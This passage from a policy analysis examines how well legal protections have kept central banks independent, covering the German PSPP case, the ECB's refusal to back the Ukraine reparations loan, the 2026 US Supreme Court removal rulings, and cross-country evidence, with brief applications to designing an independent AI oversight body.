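### The court declines to enforce its judgment

In early August 2020, one group of dissatisfied complainants asked the German court to let them see the secret papers, and another complainant asked it to make the Bundesbank stop buying bonds. In *Alliance Citizens' Will regrets decision of the Federal Constitutional Court* (2021), a statement from the complainants' side, Bündnis Bürgerwille objects that most of the documents stayed secret and that not even the judges had seen them.

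The Federal Constitutional Court refused both requests in April 2021. It held that an enforcement order can only give effect to the original judgment and cannot assess what the authorities did afterwards. The requests would have failed anyway, because the government and parliament have wide discretion in how they respond and had clearly acted. The court expressly left open whether the ECB's assessment was good enough in every respect.

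Six of the seven judges had also decided the 2020 case. They had condemned the Court of Justice for taking the ECB at its word, yet they now accepted as "plausible" the government's statement that it had spent several weeks on its review before the letter of 26 June. Perhaps they thought parliament should have the last word on whether it had done its duty, and accepting the statement also spared them a second confrontation.

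The complainants could still start a new case. No German ruling against a later ECB programme appears to have followed, although the pandemic purchases would have been easier to challenge because the ECB relaxed the two safeguards that the judges had called crucial. It did not apply the 33% limit, and it let purchases depart from the capital shares.

Complaints about other EU measures have not done well either. The Federal Constitutional Court's *Unsuccessful application for preliminary injunction against promulgation of the domestic act* (2021) reports that the judges declined to delay Germany's approval of the EU's pandemic recovery fund. They dismissed the complaints themselves in December 2022.

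### Who has the last word?

On 9 June 2021 the Commission opened an infringement case against Germany for violating the primacy of EU law, according to Agence Europe's *Karlsruhe Court judgment, European Commission takes Germany to court*. (The German court sits in Karlsruhe.) *The PSPP Judgment of the German Federal Constitutional Court* (2021) explains that the Commission wanted to stop such rulings from spreading, especially to Hungary and Poland. In October 2021, Poland's Constitutional Tribunal held that parts of the EU treaties conflicted with the Polish constitution.

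The Commission closed the German case on 2 December 2021 for three reasons, which Giegerich quotes. Germany had affirmed the primacy of EU law. It had recognised that the Court of Justice's decisions are final and that German courts cannot use constitutional complaints to decide whether EU acts are lawful. Its government had promised to use all the means at its disposal to prevent another ultra vires finding.

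These promises are remarkable because no minister can tell an independent court how to decide its next case, and Giegerich notes that the government has limited means of keeping them. But the Commission had no better option. If it had sued, the Court of Justice would have ruled on a challenge to its own authority. If Germany had lost, its government could have complied only by somehow restraining the country's judges, which is what the Commission was then accusing Poland's government of doing.

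The political scientist Höpner (2020) defends the German court's basic position. He argues that nobody disputes the Court of Justice's supremacy within the EU's powers, but that this ranking no longer makes sense when the dispute is about where those powers end. The counterargument is that someone has to settle such disputes, and that 27 national courts could draw 27 different boundaries. Both arguments are sound, and no neutral third court exists to choose between them.

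A treaty guarantee therefore depends on national courts accepting the Court of Justice's rulings as final. The Court of Justice has no officers in Frankfurt to enforce its rulings, and Bundesbank staff are subject to German law. The German court's rejection of the ruling in 2020 did little damage, because the judges asked for something the ECB could easily supply and then chose not to press further. A constitutional court packed by a government that wanted control of its central bank could use the same doctrine to hold that Article 130 went beyond what its country had agreed to.

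### Did the order to the Bundesbank breach Article 130?

A national court's order that the Bundesbank stop buying bonds seems hard to reconcile with Article 130's ban on outside instructions or with the Bundesbank's duty to follow ECB guidelines.

The German judges saw no conflict with the ban on instructing central bankers. In their view, the ban protects central bankers only when they use the powers that the treaties give them, so it does not cover a bank taking part in an ultra vires programme. A court that applies the law is also not giving instructions in the ordinary sense. The Court of Justice itself had held in the anti-fraud case that independence does not put the ECB above judicial review. And the German judges did not tell the ECB what to decide, since it could continue the programme unchanged once it had explained itself.

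The opposing view is that this argument assumes the point in dispute, which is whether the ECB had the power to act. Anyone who dislikes an interest-rate decision can claim that the ECB had no power to make it. If that claim were enough, Article 130 would protect only decisions that nobody contests. The treaties prevent this by letting only the Court of Justice declare an EU act invalid. The Court had upheld the programme, so the Bundesbank was carrying out a treaty task and no national body could order it to stop.

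The second answer is stronger as a matter of EU law, though "instruction" is still an odd word for a judgment. The German court more clearly breached the Court of Justice's sole right to rule on EU acts.

The orders to the government and parliament raise a separate problem under Article 130, which bars governments from seeking to influence the ECB's decision-makers. The judges told Germany's government to work towards getting the ECB to take a particular step, though they may have meant only that it should state a legal opinion. The Federal Constitutional Court later noted that no detailed records exist of what the government did towards the Governing Council, including through the Bundesbank. Article 130 should make people suspicious of undocumented contacts between a finance ministry and a central bank, even when the purpose is harmless.

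### The democratic objection

Voters who dislike a policy can usually elect a majority to change it, but they cannot do this with the ECB, even though its decisions affect their savings, rents and pensions. The German court therefore insists on a narrow mandate and close review.

Elected parliaments agreed to the arrangement, and majorities often bind their successors by adopting constitutions. But many of today's voters were not born when the Maastricht Treaty was signed, and they cannot withdraw their predecessors' consent without persuading 26 other countries.

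The German court is also in a weak position to object to entrenchment itself. It relied on principles in the Basic Law that no majority can amend, whereas the EU states could abolish Article 130 if they all agreed. A defender of the court would reply that entrenching rules that keep elections meaningful still leaves policy to the voters, while entrenching a central bank's independence takes some policy away from them. I find that distinction convincing, although a central bank that cannot print money for a government before an election also helps to keep elections fair.

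Another reply is that the ECB serves the whole euro area, where German voters are a minority. If the Bundesbank had withdrawn, judges in one country would have disrupted a policy that applied to 19. If the ECB needs more democratic control, strengthening the European Parliament's role would make more sense than letting each country's courts intervene.

The events of 2020 offer some support to both sides. Germany's elected parliament, whose powers the judges wanted to defend, promptly voted to accept the ECB's programme. Sceptics can answer that members had only days to read the papers and that a no vote would have set off a crisis. But the judgment led to parliamentary debates, a public hearing and questions to the Bundesbank's president, without giving anyone the power to order the ECB to act. The ECB also gave a fuller public account of the programme's side effects than its original decisions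 had contained.

A duty to explain is therefore a fairly easy way to answer part of the objection. It works best where outsiders can compare the reasons with a clear goal such as 2% inflation, and less well for a body that must decide which risks a society should accept. It does not help voters who understand the reasons and still want a different policy.

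## What did the ECB do when asked to back a wartime loan?

In the autumn of 2025, the European Commission asked the ECB whether it would lend in an emergency, so that the EU could safely make a very large loan to Ukraine. The ECB refused, citing the treaty ban on monetary financing. The refusal is useful evidence of how the treaty works under wartime pressure, but weaker evidence than it appears.

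### How the loan would have worked

After Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, the EU froze about €210 billion belonging to Russia's central bank. Most of it, €193 billion according to *The Ukraine Reparations Loan* (Paduano and Tordoir, 2025), was at Euroclear, a Belgian company that holds securities for other institutions. As the central bank's bond holdings matured, the issuers paid Euroclear in cash, which the sanctions stopped it from passing on. Euroclear therefore held the cash and owed the same amount to the Russian central bank.

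Until then the EU had used only the interest for Ukraine. But American support had dried up, and Ukraine needed about €135 billion for 2026 and 2027. The Commission proposed a "reparations loan" of €140 billion, which would use the cash itself. The Max Planck Society's *Frozen assets* explains the steps. Euroclear would lend the cash to the EU in return for an EU debt instrument, in effect an IOU. The EU would lend the money on to Ukraine, which would repay it only if Russia paid reparations. Russia would keep its claim on Euroclear. The Commission hoped this would avoid outright seizure, which might violate states' immunity under international law.

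The plan depended on all 27 governments renewing the freeze every six months. If Hungary refused, or if Washington and Moscow struck a peace deal that ended the sanctions, Russia could demand its money at once, and Euroclear would have an IOU instead of the cash. The member states were supposed to guarantee repayment, but Commission officials said that governments could not raise such sums quickly and that this could put markets under pressure. Belgium's prime minister, Bart De Wever, wanted guarantees that paid out on demand.

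A central bank can supply almost any amount of its own currency within hours, so the officials asked whether the ECB could act as lender of last resort to Euroclear Bank, the company's lending arm. A lender of last resort lends to a sound bank that has run out of cash.

### Why the ECB saw monetary financing

Article 123 TFEU bans central bank credit to governments. Euroclear Bank is not a government, but the difficulty is that the emergency loan would have covered governments' obligations.

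Suppose the sanctions lapse and Russia demands €140 billion. Under their guarantees, the governments now owe Euroclear that amount, but they have only €20 billion ready and need three months to borrow the rest. The ECB lends Euroclear €120 billion, Russia gets its money, and the governments have three months to pay. Although the loan goes through Euroclear, it has the same effect as lending the €120 billion directly to the governments. In both cases, they gain three months and the ECB depends on them for repayment.

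According to The Irish Times' *ECB refuses to provide backstop for €140bn Ukraine loan*, a reprinted *Financial Times* report, the ECB concluded in an internal analysis that the proposal amounted to funding governments directly, because the central bank would cover their obligations. The Court of Justice had reasoned similarly in Gauweiler, warning that a bond purchase could break the ban on such funding if banks acted as mere intermediaries. An advance promise from the ECB would also have made it easier for governments to sign guarantees without setting money aside to honour them.

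Paduano and Tordoir think the worry about cash was overblown. Euroclear could plead force majeure (events beyond its control) if it paid late, and under EU banking rules it would be in default only after 90 days. The guarantees would be worth at least as much as the debt to Russia, so Euroclear would be short of cash but solvent. They think this would qualify it for emergency lending from a national central bank.

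Their point about solvency is a good one, since central banks ordinarily lend to solvent banks in a panic. But Article 123 also binds national central banks, so moving the loan from the ECB to Belgium's central bank would not settle whether it was credit to governments. Emergency lending to a bank that gets into trouble unexpectedly is also easier to defend than a promise designed months earlier to cover a gap in governments' finances. The ECB's backing would have been unnecessary if the guarantees could be turned into cash in time.

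### What the ECB said in public

The ECB said publicly that "such a proposal is not under consideration" because it "would likely violate EU treaty law prohibiting monetary financing".

The rest of the account comes from unnamed sources in a *Financial Times* story published on 2 December 2025. Four people briefed on the discussions described the Commission's question, and three of them said ECB officials had called the idea impossible. Multiple officials said the bank had found that the plan violated its mandate. These accounts are firmer than the statement, which used the word "likely". Without the internal analysis, outsiders cannot tell whether the ECB rejected every possible form of support or only the one the Commission had described.

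The Commission did not publicly dispute the ECB's reading of the law. Its spokesperson said the two institutions had been in close contact since late October and the ECB had "participated actively in all the discussions". Officials began working on other ways to provide the cash.

### What governments did instead

EU governments first made the freeze on the Russian central bank's assets harder to end. On 12 December 2025, they adopted *Council Regulation (EU) 2025/2600*, which the Commission had proposed nine days earlier. It bans any transfer of those assets until Russia stops the war, pays enough reparations for Ukraine to rebuild without harm to the EU's economy, and no longer poses a serious risk to that economy. The Commission must review the ban every year, with the first review due by 31 December 2026.

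Under the old sanctions, the freeze ended unless all 27 governments renewed it, so Hungary could release the money by withholding its vote. The regulation keeps the freeze in place until the Commission proposes to wind it down and a qualified majority of governments agrees.

The plan for a reparations loan continued after the ECB's refusal, and the proposed amount grew. By mid-December the Commission was proposing up to €210 billion, of which €115 billion would go to integrating and expanding Ukraine's defence industry, €50 billion to Ukraine's budget and €45 billion to repaying an earlier G7 loan. National guarantees would cover the full amount. Paduano and Tordoir counted five governments that seemed unwilling to provide their shares, leaving a gap of €9.2 billion. If Italy had also stayed out, the gap would have grown by another €25.1 billion.

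EU leaders met on 18 December and chose a simpler plan. The EU would borrow €90 billion on the capital markets, secured by its budget, and lend it to Ukraine without interest over two years. The budget change required unanimity, and Hungary opposed joint debt. The leaders won Hungary's agreement by exempting it, Czechia and Slovakia from liability. As under the earlier plan, Ukraine repays only if it receives reparations. The EU reserved the right to use the Russian assets to repay the loan, so the dispute over them may return.

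### How Article 122 avoids a veto

EU sanctions normally begin with a foreign policy decision that every government must support. Article 122(1) TFEU instead lets the Council of Ministers adopt measures "appropriate to the economic situation", in a spirit of solidarity between member states. The Commission proposes a measure, and the Council can adopt it by a qualified majority of at least 15 of the 27 states, representing at least 65% of the EU's population. The European Parliament has no vote.

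*Article 122 TFEU*, an analysis by the Swedish Institute for European Policy Studies (SIEPS), traces how governments have come to rely on this clause. They adopted five regulations under it in the 12 years before 2022, six in 2022 and 2023, and two in 2025. The other 2025 regulation created SAFE, a programme of loans for buying defence equipment.

The clause mentions "severe difficulties" in the supply of certain products, notably energy, as a particular reason for acting. Freezing a foreign central bank's reserves is very different from responding to an energy shortage. *From Security to Economics* (Verfassungsblog, 2025) argues that the freeze is still mainly foreign policy and that the Council exceeded its treaty powers. It adds that a faulty legal basis could undermine the assets' value as security for the €90 billion loan.

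Viktor Orbán, then Hungary's prime minister, called the step unlawful. Belgium voted for the regulation but reportedly joined Italy, Bulgaria and Malta in stating that the decision should not set a precedent for avoiding unanimity in foreign policy.

The Council argues in its defence that the war has done great economic damage. According to the regulation, the median member state's growth in 2022 and 2023 was 1.9 percentage points a year below forecast, and governments spent more than €365 billion protecting people and firms from high energy prices. Russia would probably spend any returned money on the war. That could lead to more sabotage and cyberattacks inside the EU, and a longer war would cost European taxpayers more. Paduano and Tordoir find this argument robust and note that the Court of Justice usually gives EU institutions wide discretion in emergencies.

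The damage is real, but by the same argument sending tanks to Ukraine would be economic policy, since it might also shorten the war and so help the European economy. Hardly anyone would call it that. The critics' reading of the treaty is more natural. The Council could still win in court, because the judges in Gauweiler classified the ECB's bond plan mainly by its stated aim, and this regulation's 31 introductory paragraphs present its aim as economic.

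### The court cases

The Russian central bank sued on 27 February 2026 over the EU regulation freezing its assets, according to Interfax's *CBR challenges regulation blocking its assets in EU court* (2026). O'Kane (2026) reports in *Russian Central Bank begins EU Court challenge to regulation freezing its assets* that the bank claims the freeze violates its property rights, its access to justice and its sovereign immunity. The bank also argues that the Council should have used Article 215, the treaty's sanctions clause, and that this required unanimity.

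The EU's General Court had not ruled on the case, T-150/26, by October 2026 and was still deciding who could take part. It admitted 12 governments, the Commission and the EU's foreign policy chief on the Council's side, according to the Russian legal news agency РАПСИ's *Суд ЕС расширил число сторон в деле о заморозке активов ЦБ России* (2026). The 12 include Germany and France but not Belgium, which holds most of the money.

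Hungary also sued to annul the regulation. The Austrian Parliament's *Case before the General Court of the European Union Case C-186/26* (2026) records the suit in March. Hungary has since changed its government, and РАПСИ's *Суд ЕС удовлетворил запрос Венгрии об отзыве жалоб по финансированию ВСУ* (2026) reports that in November it withdrew two lawsuits about money for Ukraine's armed forces. Neither concerned the regulation, and it is unclear what has happened to Hungary's suit against the freeze.

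A separate case, still pending in the spring of 2026, may settle how far Article 122 extends. In August 2025 the European Parliament sued the Council over SAFE, although it supported the loans and asked the Court to keep them in force in the meantime. Finabel (2026), a body for cooperation between European armies, calls the case a test of the clause's outer limits.

By calling the freeze economic policy, the Council escaped the national veto but made judicial review harder to avoid. In September 2026 the General Court dismissed an older Hungarian case about revenues from the frozen assets. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgment of the General Court in Case T-457/24* (2026) explains that the court had no jurisdiction because the decision was directly related to political or strategic choices in foreign policy. The Council can hardly use that argument for a measure it has classified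 as economic. SIEPS expects the Court to keep the regulation's effects in place even if the Council loses.

### Did the treaty make the refusal possible?

The ECB gave Article 123 as its reason for refusing to back the loan, and the Commission looked for backing elsewhere. Several facts weaken the inference that the ECB could refuse in wartime because that article is in a treaty.

The Commission only asked whether the ECB would back the loan. Nobody is known to have ordered the ECB to lend or threatened its officials, so the episode barely tested the ban on instructions in Article 130. No court checked the ECB's reasoning either. A central bank without treaty protection might also have refused to back €140 billion of commitments made by others.

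Others also had concerns about the loan. According to The Brussels Times' *ECB will not back EU loan to Ukraine*, Euroclear and the National Bank of Belgium had sent letters warning of the plan's risks, and Euroclear's director would not rule out suing the EU. Several governments were unwilling to sign what diplomats called a "blank check". Belgium's objections probably mattered more, although it had no legal veto over the loan. Dimitri Spieker, a legal scholar quoted by the Max Planck Society, attributes the result to solidarity with Belgium, which bore most of the risk.

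Governments also found other money, but that matters less than it seems in hindsight, because joint borrowing was still blocked when the ECB refused. As late as 18 December, Paduano and Tordoir saw "no obvious alternative" to the reparations loan. The ECB could not have known that the leaders would win Hungary over, so its refusal carried some risk for Ukraine.

Governments turned the new freeze from a proposal into law in nine days. If the ban on monetary financing had been in an ordinary EU regulation, a similar majority might have suspended it just as fast for the length of the war. Because the ban is in the treaty, they would have needed every state's consent, including Hungary's. Governments used Article 122 to avoid a voting rule that applies to foreign policy, but the ban applies whatever they call a measure. They could not have used Article 122 to suspend the ban either, because a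 regulation ranks below the treaties. There is no sign that they wanted to suspend it, so this argument is about what the treaty would have prevented.

### Refusing and preventing

The ECB could refuse the Commission by doing nothing, because Euroclear could not draw on the ECB's money without its cooperation and no minister could make the loan instead. A body that controls something others need can often defend its position by withholding it, at least until they replace its leaders or find a substitute.

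The ECB's independence protected its own balance sheet, but it did not let the bank control what governments did with their own money and laws. Politicians still decided how to pay for Ukraine's defence. Within three weeks of the news that the ECB had refused to back the loan, governments froze the Russian assets indefinitely and agreed to borrow €90 billion, and the ECB could not have stopped them from doing either.

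An AI overseer would mostly have to stop others from acting. If a defence ministry already has a copy of an AI system, it can run the system without the overseer's approval, so a ban works only if officials obey it or someone makes them. The overseer would be closer to the ECB's position if it controlled something the ministry needed, such as the computers that run the system.

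## Does independence written in an ordinary statute hold up less well?

When the ECB refused to back the loan to Ukraine, no majority of governments could have repealed the ban it relied on. Most independent bodies are protected only by an ordinary statute. On 29 June 2026 the US Supreme Court decided two cases about such bodies. It let President Trump fire a member of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) at will, but kept a governor of the Federal Reserve, America's central bank, in office. Congress had not repealed either official's for-cause protection, which let the president dismiss them only for stated reasons such as misconduct.

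### How the FTC lost its protection

The FTC enforces competition and consumer protection law. It has five commissioners with seven-year terms, and under its 1914 statute the president could remove a commissioner only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office". In March 2025 Trump fired the two remaining Democrats, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya, without accusing them of any of these. He told them that their service was inconsistent with his administration's priorities and that Article II of the Constitution, which gives the president the executive power, allowed him to remove them.

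Slaughter sued, with both the statute and a precedent on her side. The Supreme Court had upheld the same protection in Humphrey's Executor, a 1935 case about an FTC commissioner whom President Roosevelt had fired. A district court ordered the government to let Slaughter work, but the Supreme Court suspended that order and took the case before the appeals court had decided it.

The Supreme Court overruled *Humphrey's Executor* by six votes to three in *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026), a final ruling on the law. Chief Justice Roberts reasoned that the Constitution gives the executive power to the president, who cannot carry out the laws alone. Because the officials who help are using the president's power, he argued, the president must be able to remove those he does not trust. The Constitution has no clause on the president's power to remove officials, and Roberts relied heavily on a debate in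 1789, when the First Congress set up the first government departments and, on his reading, accepted that the president could dismiss their heads.

Humphrey's Executor avoided this conclusion by describing the FTC as a body that used no executive power. Roberts thought nobody could believe that now. The FTC writes binding rules, decides cases against companies in-house, and sues them in federal court, where in 2025 it obtained a $2.5 billion judgment against Amazon.

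Justice Sotomayor dissented, joined by Justices Kagan and Jackson. She argued that the founders held varied views on removal, and that Congress had spent 90 years building agencies on the Court's promise that it could protect their leaders from being fired. She listed bodies that may now come under presidential control, including the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. She also pointed out that other safeguards depend on this protection. A rule that both parties must have seats on a commission means little if the president can fire everyone from the other party. The National Law Review notes that the FTC was left with two commissioners, both from Trump's party.

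Justice Gorsuch voted with the majority but worried that Congress might never have given these agencies such broad powers if it had known that presidents would control them. The agencies still have those powers, and a president would probably veto any attempt to take them back, so Congress would need two-thirds of both houses to override the veto. This matters to anyone designing a powerful independent body, because the body can keep its powers after losing the independence that justified them.

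### How Lisa Cook kept her seat

Lisa Cook joined the Federal Reserve's Board of Governors in 2022, and her current term runs until 2038. On 20 August 2025 the head of the federal housing finance agency published a letter accusing her of mortgage fraud, which she denies. The letter alleged that in 2021, before she joined the board, she had claimed two homes as her principal residence at the same time. Less than half an hour later Trump called on her to resign, and on 25 August he announced that he had fired her. No president had ever tried to fire a governor in the Federal Reserve's 111-year history.

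The Federal Reserve Act lets the president remove a governor "for cause" but does not define the phrase. A district court held that it covered only conduct in office and ordered the Federal Reserve to keep Cook while she sued. The government asked the Supreme Court to suspend that order, so *Trump v. Cook* (2026) decided only whether she would stay in office during the lawsuit. The Court ruled five to four that she would. Roberts again wrote the opinion, joined this time by Justice Kavanaugh and the three justices who had dissented in the FTC case.

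The government argued that courts could not review a president's finding of cause, that almost any concern about a governor's conduct or fitness would count as cause, and that a court could not keep a fired governor in office while the case was pending. Roberts replied that accepting any one of these arguments would in effect let a president fire governors at will. He wrote that cause must meet a "substantial threshold", which depends partly on how serious the misconduct is and how closely it relates to the job. He did not accept Cook's narrower definition either, and he left open whether mortgage fraud would be enough.

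Cook won on procedure. An official with a fixed term who can be removed only for cause is entitled to an explanation of the evidence, a way to respond and a deadline for doing so. The government said that Trump had given her notice in a social media post, which read "Cook must resign, now!!!" and linked to a news article.

The majority also ruled that the Federal Reserve's protection is constitutional, which the government had not disputed but Justice Thomas did in his dissent. If everyone who uses executive power must answer to the president, it is hard to see why central bankers should be different. Roberts answered that the founding generation had kept monetary policy out of the president's hands and that the Federal Reserve continues that tradition. Congress chartered the First Bank of the United States in 1791 and the Second in 1816. Private shareholders chose the First Bank's directors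 and 20 of the Second Bank's 25, and the president could remove only the other five.

Thomas objected that those banks had no governmental power. They did not officially set monetary policy, regulate other banks or act as lender of last resort. Justice Barrett asked how history could support both a categorical rule and an exception to it, and thought the Court should not have settled the question when neither side had argued it. Justice Alito, joined by Gorsuch, also wanted a much narrower ruling.

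The dissenters make the stronger historical argument. The Second Bank is an odd model of secure independence, since it came to an end after President Jackson vetoed the renewal of its charter in 1832. The likely consequences seem to have strongly influenced at least one member of the majority. Kavanaugh wrote that even temporary doubt about the Federal Reserve's status could cause turmoil in the American and world economies, a risk that a court would see with few other bodies.

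The exception also protects the Federal Reserve only from the president. Congress could still delete the words "for cause" by passing an ordinary law, as the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Cook and For-Cause Removal of Federal Reserve Governors* (2026) points out.

### The second attempt to remove Cook

The ruling left Trump free to try again with a proper procedure, and he did so in October 2026. According to PBS News' *Trump establishes committee to investigate Federal Reserve's Lisa Cook* (2026), he created a committee by memo and wrote that Cook "shall" attend a White House hearing on 5 November. The administration calls it a "committee of inquiry", a phrase Roberts had used for a formal panel that President Taft set up before firing two officials. Roberts cited that panel as an example of more procedure than the law requires.

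The committee consists of Trump's top economic adviser, Kevin Hassett, and two other people Trump chose for government posts. Both sides asked the judge on 6 November to put the lawsuit on hold, according to Raw Story's *Trump sics ‘committee of inquiry’ on Lisa Cook* (2026). ABC News' *Federal Reserve's Cook refuses to participate in White House hearing* (2026) reports that Cook's lawyer declined the invitation on 17 November and called the panel a façade for a decision already made. The administration had warned that the committee might hold her absence against her. The hearing is now due on 14 December, according to Talking Points Memo's *Fed Governor Lisa Cook Won’t Attend ‘Unfair Hearing’ in Surreal, SCOTUS-Caused Performance* (2026).

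A right to a hearing delays a removal and creates a record that a court can examine, but it will not stop a president who has already decided to fire an official. If Trump fires Cook again, judges will have to decide what counts as cause and whether the evidence shows it.

So far, the statute has protected Cook better in one respect than the treaty protected Ilmārs Rimšēvičs, the governor of Latvia's central bank. American courts have kept her in her post for more than 14 months while she sues, whereas he spent a year out of office before the Court of Justice annulled his suspension. In the short run, whether the protection is in a treaty or a statute matters less than whether a judge will act quickly and officials will obey.

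### Could a new body get the same exception?

Under the FTC ruling, an agency uses executive power whenever it carries out a mandate from Congress against private parties. An AI overseer that ordered a company not to release a system would therefore be using executive power. The president could then fire its head at will, however strong the for-cause protection Congress had written.

The overseer would need something like the Federal Reserve's history to escape this rule. The Congressional Research Service expects the Court to look for comparable institutions from the founding era. Barrett asked whether history might support other exceptions and noted that the majority had not answered.

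A lawyer for the overseer could instead argue from principle. The founders kept money away from politicians because politicians are tempted to sacrifice the future to immediate needs, and the same could be true of dangerous technology. Sotomayor similarly asks why the exception should stop at monetary policy. But the majority tied it to two particular banks. The nearest thing to advanced AI in the 1790s was probably weaponry, and the Constitution makes the president commander in chief. An override on security grounds would therefore come where the president's claim to control is strongest.

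Congress could try placing AI oversight inside the Federal Reserve, but Roberts seems to have foreseen something like this. In a footnote to the Cook opinion, he warns that the ruling does not suggest Congress could give the Federal Reserve new regulatory powers "attenuated from monetary policy". Congress might be able to let it check how banks use AI, but almost certainly could not let it decide which systems a laboratory may release.

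In the FTC case, the Supreme Court did not decide whether Congress may protect the judges of specialised courts such as the Tax Court, and it recognised that a body may investigate and inform Congress without using executive power. Congress might therefore be able to protect a panel of experts who test AI systems and publish what they find, while officials under the president decide whether to act. Such a panel could not stop the release of an AI system, though it could embarrass a president who ignored it.

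Congress can also protect how a commission makes decisions instead of protecting its members from removal. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) suggests quorum rules, which stop a commission from acting when too few members are present, and rules that require more than a bare majority to approve a decision.

Suppose an AI commission has five members, three of them from the president's party, and needs four votes to lift a ban on a system. The president wants the ban lifted and fires the two opposition members when they refuse. Only three members are left, so the commission cannot lift the ban until the Senate confirms a replacement who will vote for it. But the same firings would also stop the commission from banning anything new. If companies may release a system unless the commission objects, a president can prevent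 new bans by emptying seats. These rules therefore help only if the law keeps a system off the market until the commission approves it.

### Statutes with an override built in

Some legislatures grant independence and say in the same statute how a government may suspend it. Britain did this when it gave the Bank of England control of interest rates. Under section 19 of the Bank of England Act 1998, the Treasury may direct the Bank on monetary policy in extreme economic circumstances. Canada adopted a similar power earlier, after a dispute between the government and the central bank. In 1961 the government tried to remove the bank's governor, James Coyne, over his tight monetary policy, with a bill declaring his office vacant. The Senate rejected the bill, but Coyne resigned anyway. His successor, Louis Rasminsky, took the job on the understanding that the government could overrule the bank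 if it did so openly, and Parliament put this into law in 1967.

| | Britain | Canada |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides | The Treasury, after consulting the Bank's governor | The finance minister, after consulting the governor and with cabinet approval |
| When | The public interest and "extreme economic circumstances" require it | The minister and the bank still disagree on monetary policy after consulting |
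| Form | An order laid before Parliament | A written directive in specific terms, published at once and laid before Parliament |
| Time limit | 28 days unless both Houses approve it, and three months at most | A period that the directive must state |

By the end of the pandemic, no government had used either power. One explanation is that the conditions deter ministers. A minister who wanted lower interest rates would have to say so in public, accept responsibility for the result and probably lose the governor, who would find it hard to stay after a directive. Investors would notice too. Without a lawful route, the same minister might pressure the governor in private.

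The other explanation is that a central bank may give in before the government issues a directive, because it knows the government can overrule it. The power would then influence policy without appearing in the record, and the lack of directives would not show that the bank was independent. Both explanations are probably true to some extent, and a count of directives cannot show how much each contributes.

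Governments will want a way to override an AI overseer in an emergency for the same reasons, and a lawful override with a time limit is better than an improvised one. The British and Canadian clauses restrain ministers mainly because ministers must act in public, so a similar clause that didn't require publication would lose most of its value. On security matters, though, a government would ask to keep the order, or at least its reasons, secret. Parliament could hardly debate an order to release an AI system to the armed forces if it did not know what the system could do.

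### Turkey's dismissed governors

Turkey shows how quickly legal protection can be lost when one leader controls both the government and the means of changing the law. After a financial crisis in 2001, parliament gave the central bank independence in setting interest rates, and its governor had a five-year term. A referendum in 2017 created a powerful executive presidency. In July 2018, decrees implementing this system brought the governor's post under the president's general power to appoint and dismiss senior officials.

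President Erdoğan, who holds that high interest rates cause inflation, used the power a year later. In July 2019 he dismissed Murat Çetinkaya, who had not cut rates as he wished. He dismissed Çetinkaya's successor, Murat Uysal, in November 2020, and the next governor, Naci Ağbal, in March 2021, two days after the bank raised its main rate to 19%. The lira fell sharply after Ağbal's dismissal, and the new governor began cutting rates that September. By October 2022 official inflation had passed 85%, although energy prices were also rising around the world.

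A governor in the EU could have challenged such a dismissal before the Court of Justice, but a Turkish governor had no foreign court with comparable power to reinstate him.

Putting the central bank's independence in Turkey's constitution might have slowed Erdoğan down. But his side had just won a referendum that rewrote much of the constitution, and it could have included the central bank in those changes. Constitutional protection helps much less against a leader who can win constitutional votes than against a government with an ordinary majority.

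### What the cross-country data show

Economists have tried to measure whether legal independence works. Cukierman, Webb and Neyapti (1992), in *Measuring the Independence of Central Banks and Its Effect on Policy Outcomes*, used data on up to 72 countries from 1950 to 1989. They scored 16 features of each central bank's law from 0 to 1, such as the governor's term, the grounds for dismissal, and who has final authority over monetary policy. Limits on lending to the government made up half of the combined score.

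Industrial countries whose central banks had higher legal independence scores had lower inflation. In developing countries, the legal score was only weakly related to inflation. How often governors changed was more informative, and countries that replaced them frequently had higher inflation. At 0.25 changes a year, the average governor lasts four years, about as long as many governments. Turkey changed governors five times in the ten years from 2014 to 2023, a rate of 0.5 a year.

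High turnover may result from inflation as well as cause it, because governments fire governors when prices rise too fast. Still, the contrast suggests that a legal text is a poor guide to practice where governments do not feel bound by the law.

On paper, central bank laws protect independence much more strongly than they used to. *Trends in Central Bank Independence* (Romelli, 2024) scores 42 features of these laws in 155 countries from 1923 to 2023 and counts 370 reforms. The general trend is towards more independence, and it continued after the 2008 financial crisis.

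Politicians also continued to press central banks. Binder (2021), in *Political Pressure on Central Banks*, searched analysts' country reports on 118 central banks from 2010 to 2018 for signs of this pressure. On average, about 10% of the banks were under reported pressure, almost always to loosen monetary policy, and these included banks with strong legal protection. Inflation tended to be higher and to last longer where governments applied pressure. The method can't detect pressure that analysts never heard about, and it may detect more in countries with a free press. Even so, the findings suggest that a good law doesn't keep politicians away, though it can make it easier for a central banker to refuse them.

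Whether the banker can refuse depends on the rest of the political system, according to *When Does Policy Reform Work?* (Acemoglu, Johnson, Querubín and colleagues, 2008). The paper compares inflation before and after countries reformed their central bank laws, grouping the countries by how tightly courts, legislatures and other institutions constrained their rulers. Reform reduced inflation most clearly in the middle group. It did little where constraints were weakest, presumably because rulers ignored the new law, and little where constraints were strongest, since policy there was already fairly sound.

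They also found that in countries where reform brought inflation down, government spending tended to rise. This matters for any independent body, because politicians who could no longer please their supporters with easy money seem to have found another way to do it. EU governments behaved a little like this in 2025, when they borrowed for Ukraine after the ECB had refused to help.

### Does the rank of the law matter?

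None of these studies answers the question directly. The usual indices score what a central bank's law contains and largely ignore how hard that law is to change. A five-year term for the governor earns the same points whether it is set by a treaty or by a law that parliament could quickly repeal.

*Inflation Performance and Constitutional Central Bank Independence* (Gutiérrez 2003), an International Monetary Fund paper on Latin America and the Caribbean, comes closer. It found lower inflation in countries whose constitutions protected the central bank's independence. That may be because entrenchment helps, or because countries that had already turned against inflation were more willing to put the bank in their constitutions. Germany had low inflation for decades before the ECB existed, with an independent central bank under an ordinary law, but it also had a strong dislike of inflation.

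A convincing test would need countries that moved the same rule from a statute to a constitution, at a time unrelated to their economic troubles, and changed nothing else. Such cases are rare because governments tend to rewrite constitutions after a crisis or a change of regime. Treaties are even harder to study. Only a few central banks rest on one, mostly in currency unions such as the euro area and those of West and Central Africa, and joining a currency union changes far more than the central bank's legal status. Low inflation is also an imperfect measure of whether a body can resist its government, and it provides almost no evidence about resistance to an order given on security grounds.

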